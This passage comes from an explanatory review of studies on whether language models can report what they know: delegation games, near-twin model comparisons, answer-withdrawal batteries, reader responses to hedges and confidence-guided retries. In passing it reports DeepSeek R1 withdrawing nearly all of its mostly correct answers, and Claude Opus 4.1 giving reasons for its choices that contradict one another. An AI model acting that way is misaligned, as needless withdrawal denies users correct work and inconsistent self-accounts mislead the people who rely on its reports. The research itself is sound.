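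A model can score well by judging the difficulty of the question instead of its own memory. Suppose a model says "familiar" about 100 easy questions and "unknown" about 100 hard ones, then recognises 90 of the easy answers and 30 of the hard ones. Over all 200 questions, its replies predict recognition with an AUROC of 0.81. Within either group the AUROC is 0.5, because the model gives the same reply every time. Anyone with a rough idea of what language models know could have sorted the questions the same way.

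Researchers can estimate how hard a question is from its topic, its length, or the fame of the people in it. Other models' failures are a stricter baseline, because they also reflect causes of difficulty that nobody has thought to measure. In Xia and colleagues' study, other models' failures were a better predictor of which words a model would fail to name than any signal from the model itself. A strict test of a report would therefore start with a prediction based on everything an outsider could know, including how often other models recognise the answer, and then check whether adding the report improves the prediction.

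A prediction based on the question's general difficulty is just as useful to a user who only wants to know whether to offer a list of options. But the reply is then misleading as a description of the model, and an outside program could make the same prediction with no need to train the model to report anything.

### Games that depend on self-knowledge

Ackerman distrusts self-reports, so he tested what models do with any knowledge they have of themselves. He took the idea from research on animals, which can't describe their confidence but can skip a test when unsure. He used models released between early 2024 and August 2025.

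In the *Delegate Game*, a model sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate. The model has already seen how the teammate did on earlier questions. The team's goal is to get as many right answers as possible, so a model that can tell what it knows should keep the questions it would get right and pass the rest to its teammate. Ackerman had already tested each model separately on the same questions, so he could compare its choices in the game with its results on that test.

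He then removed the part of the relation that difficulty could explain. His controls included the topic, answer type, human difficulty ratings where available, question length and the share of characters that were not letters. For models whose token probabilities he could see, he also asked what percentage of college-educated people would know the answer.

After these controls, many models still chose better than chance, but the correlation between their choices and the correctness of their earlier answers never exceeded 0.3. Correctness is a crude measure of a model's confidence, since a confident model can be wrong. When Ackerman instead used how widely the model spread its probability over the possible answers, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did better on both measures.

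Signs of difficulty in the question often influenced the choices at least as much, and the models sometimes misread these signs. Several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, even though they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped its team beat the better of its two members, by 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones.

This is reasonable evidence of a modest signal beyond the listed features. However, the controls did not include the strictest baseline, which is how often other models failed each question. A model could have learned which questions are hard for models in general, which is not the same as being hard for college graduates.

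Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, measures whether a model knows *what* it would answer. The model sees a question from the earlier test and is told that its previous answer was wrong, but not what that answer was. To avoid repeating it, the model has to work out what it would have said and choose something else. In a control version, the model is told only that its response was lost.

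Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but at best about half as often as they should have. Some of the changes could have come from adding randomness or choosing an implausible option. Only three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) had results on both sets of questions that these strategies did not explain.

Models that did well in one game often did not do well in the other. Ackerman compares this with the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which people sense that they know a word but cannot recall it. The comparison is loose, because the models in the Delegate Game could usually produce an answer, and he did not test whether they could recognise an answer they had failed to give.

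### Comparing a model with its near twin

If a model has access to its own states, it should describe itself better than it describes another model. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour, such as the second character of the reply they would give to a prompt. The models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same facts did. But they had no such advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway their answers, and they failed to predict some properties of longer responses. The training also brought no clear improvement on other tests of self-knowledge.

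Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that model A may predict itself better than a differently trained model B predicts A simply because B differs from A in many ways. Ruling this out requires a B that is almost the same as A, so they included versions of one model that differ only in the random numbers used to start training.

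They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. For pairs of sentences in which one is grammatical and the other is not, they proceeded as follows:

1. They calculated how much more probable each model found one sentence than the other.
2. They asked the model in words which sentence was better, and measured how strongly it favoured each reply.
3. They correlated one model's replies with its own sentence probabilities, and with those of every other model.
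4. They checked whether the correlation was higher within a model than its similarity to the others would predict.

A model's replies correlated only weakly with its own probabilities, never above 0.25, and matched the probabilities of closely related models about as well. The result was the same when models chose the better next word in news, encyclopedia text and nonsense. The models usually replied correctly where a correct reply existed, so they had understood the questions. They seem to have answered from general knowledge of language rather than by consulting their own probabilities.

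Comparing nearly identical models is a weak test of self-access, because if two models assign almost the same probabilities, even a perfect report from one will fit the other almost as well. But the self-advantage was also missing for pairs that differed measurably, such as a model before and after fine-tuning. The study's subject matter is a more important limit for partial recall, because a model can judge grammar by rules it has read about but can't use a rule to work out whether it remembers who played at the Boardwalk. The study also used models with no training in self-report, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better.

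Ackerman found that models' choices contain some information beyond obvious signs of difficulty, while Song and colleagues found no information in a model's replies that was missing from a closely related model's replies. These results are compatible because both would hold if similar models shared the same signal. The slight advantage that Kadavath and colleagues found for models judging themselves also suggests that any private information is limited.

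### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested newer models with 524 questions in six areas, from learning invented words to comparing numbers. After each answer in the first five areas, the model had to choose whether to keep or withdraw it, and whether to bet on it. The main score, the *withdraw delta*, is the share of wrong answers that the model withdraws minus the share of right answers that it withdraws, so a positive score means the model is more likely to withdraw an answer when it is wrong.

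The 20 models behaved very differently:

- Five, including four Gemini models, kept at least 95% of their answers, with a withdraw delta near zero.
- DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91–99% of its answers in every area, although nearly all of them were right in four of the five.
- Eight withdrew selectively. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average withdraw delta, at 39 percentage points.

All the models scored poorly, from 50% to 75%, on eight questions about the limits of their own knowledge. Recognizing those limits is the ability closest to partial recall, but eight questions are too few to compare models.

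Response style affects the withdraw delta. If models A and B in the table above withdrew every answer they were unsure of, A would score 45 points and B only 18, though they monitor themselves equally well. Cacioli acknowledges that the choice to keep or withdraw an answer may measure style as much as monitoring. The scores predict how useful a model's withdrawals would be to a user, but they are weaker evidence of what the model can detect.

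Cacioli also concludes that the rankings for accuracy and self-monitoring are largely inverted. Some accurate models do monitor themselves poorly, but the correlation between accuracy and average withdraw delta was 0.16, which suggests that the two are nearly unrelated.

In the sixth area, the model chose how to proceed before answering. A right answer earned one point without help and half a point with a hint, and declining earned a quarter of a point. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 98.6% of these questions directly, and Cacioli takes this as a sign that a model can monitor its answers without regulating its behaviour in advance. But using a hint earned at most half a point, so answering directly was the best choice whenever the model was more likely than not to be right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.91 points per question, so it may have chosen sensibly. A better test would use questions that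 the model usually fails and reduce the penalty for using a hint.

### Learning the words without the state

Fine-tuning could teach a model to talk about partial recall without linking the words to its memory. Suppose most training questions labelled "would recognise it" concern fairly well-known bands, and most labelled "unknown" concern obscure ones. The model could then learn to choose a phrase based on how famous the band is. Its replies would sound natural and often be right, but removing the link between Oasis and the Boardwalk from the model would not change them.

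Pretraining could have a similar effect. Earlier researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models then described their own code as insecure. Song and colleagues suggest that pretraining text may already connect such code with such descriptions. If so, the model would not have to observe its own behaviour. In the Delegate Game, Claude Opus 4.1 often volunteered reasons for its choices, but these contradicted one another across responses and sometimes within a single response.

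A control with shuffled labels, like the one in Cacioli's earlier training study, shows only that a model has learned more than the format. To test whether it has also learned more than which questions are generally hard, researchers could train a copy on labels that describe a different model. If the copy's reports predicted its own recognition as well as the original's reports predicted the original's, then the original's labels would have taught it nothing specific to itself.

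They could also teach the model the missing fact and ask again, without retraining it to report. If its reports depend on recall, its report on that fact should change, and its reports on similar facts it has not learned should stay the same. Fu and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that a model would pass this test, because their model's judgments became less accurate as it learned new facts, until they retrained it to make those judgments.

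### How readers respond to expressed uncertainty

A true report helps only if the reader uses it sensibly. In an early experiment, described in *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but…"). Everyone could use other sources.

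| | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Answered correctly | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |
| Did their own internet search | 93% | 19% | 27% | 23% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. General hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. People who saw first-person hedges still did no better than those who had no AI, but Kim and colleagues had made the AI wrong half of the time, which put it at a disadvantage in that comparison. They also placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was wrong.

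The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from people becoming more cautious in general. When the AI was wrong, people who never saw a hedge answered correctly 33% of the time. People in the first-person group answered correctly 52% of the time when the wrong answer was hedged and 44% when it wasn't. Seeing some hedges apparently made people check the other answers too. It also made them less willing to use the system.

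Readers might gain more from hedges that match a model's internal confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read a model's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was right. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' estimates reached only about 0.59 to 0.60, because the explanations sounded convincing whether or not the answer was right. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors.

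In a further experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When the researchers kept only the cases where this wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates were better calibrated and distinguished better between right and wrong answers.

But the readers' own answers to multiple-choice questions did not improve. They followed the model 82% of the time, and when they chose a different answer, they were right less often than the model (33% against 39%). They could tell that an answer was doubtful but had no better one. A report of partial recall might help such readers more than a hedge does if it also included a next step, such as giving the model a list of options.

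Readers don't always take more care when they get more detailed information. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The other groups saw it for the whole answer, for each reasoning step or for each word.

Confidence scores for individual words made people agree with the model more often. Scores for reasoning steps did not, but they led people to check less outside the system. Scores for the whole answer or for steps also lowered people's confidence in their own answers. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The three displays differed in design and in how the researchers calculated the scores, so the level of detail may not explain all of the differences. The scores were often too high for wrong answers, which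 limited how much they could help.

Marking a few words as doubtful may make the rest look safe, which could explain the word scores. Partial answers carry the same risk, as with the wrong birth year that Gemma gave for Harold Urey. None of these three studies gave readers a report of partial recall, so they don't show whether people would respond to "I would recognise it" by offering options or by trusting the model's next guess.

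### Deciding when to try again

A program can also act on a model's reports without a reader. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, asked nine models to rate their chance of success from 0 to 1 before solving a problem, and their confidence afterwards. Both ratings predicted success to some extent, but the models did not reliably reason for longer when their ratings were low.

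The researchers therefore built a program that makes the decision for the model:

1. The model gives its first rating before it starts to work on the problem. Cao and colleagues call this a feeling of knowing, although it predicts solving a problem and not recognising an answer.
2. It solves the problem, rates its confidence in the answer and gives a reason for that rating.
3. A small classifier uses both ratings to accept the answer or order another attempt. The researchers train it for each model on 100 separate problems.
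4. On a new attempt, the model sees its earlier answers, ratings and reasons, but not its earlier working, so that it is less likely to repeat a mistake.
5. If there are several attempts, the model compares them and selects one, without seeing the ratings.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1,859 problems in science, programming and the interpretation of images.

| Method | Accuracy | Average attempts | Cost per problem |
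|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| The model criticises and revises its answer | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Four attempts at every problem, then a combined answer | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| New attempts guided by the ratings | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

The guided method got more right answers than making four attempts at every problem, and it cost a little over half as much. Compared with a single attempt, each additional right answer cost about $5.70 with the guided method and about $21 with four attempts. Self-criticism cost about $4 per additional right answer, but produced only half as many as the guided method. The guided method helped most on hard programming problems, where accuracy rose from 55% to 75%. On easy ones, accuracy fell slightly, from 95.4% to 94.7%.

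Not all of this gain comes from self-monitoring. The guided method, unlike the fixed one, also tells the model what it doubted last time, and Cao and colleagues attribute the improvement to both the decision rule and this feedback. The rating before the attempt may contribute little. In the one set of results that shows its effect, adding it to the later rating raised the AUROC from 0.745 to 0.757.

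The ratings also varied little between attempts at the same problem and did not reliably identify the best attempt, which is why the program hides them at the final step. They may therefore mostly reflect how hard a problem is, as in the example of the 200 questions. That is enough for deciding where to use more computation, because this requires only an accurate prediction, whatever its cause.

Cao and colleagues did not test factual recall. To help decide when a model should think longer about a factual question, a report of partial recall would have to predict which questions benefit from more thinking, and do so better than a low confidence rating or a measure of general difficulty does.
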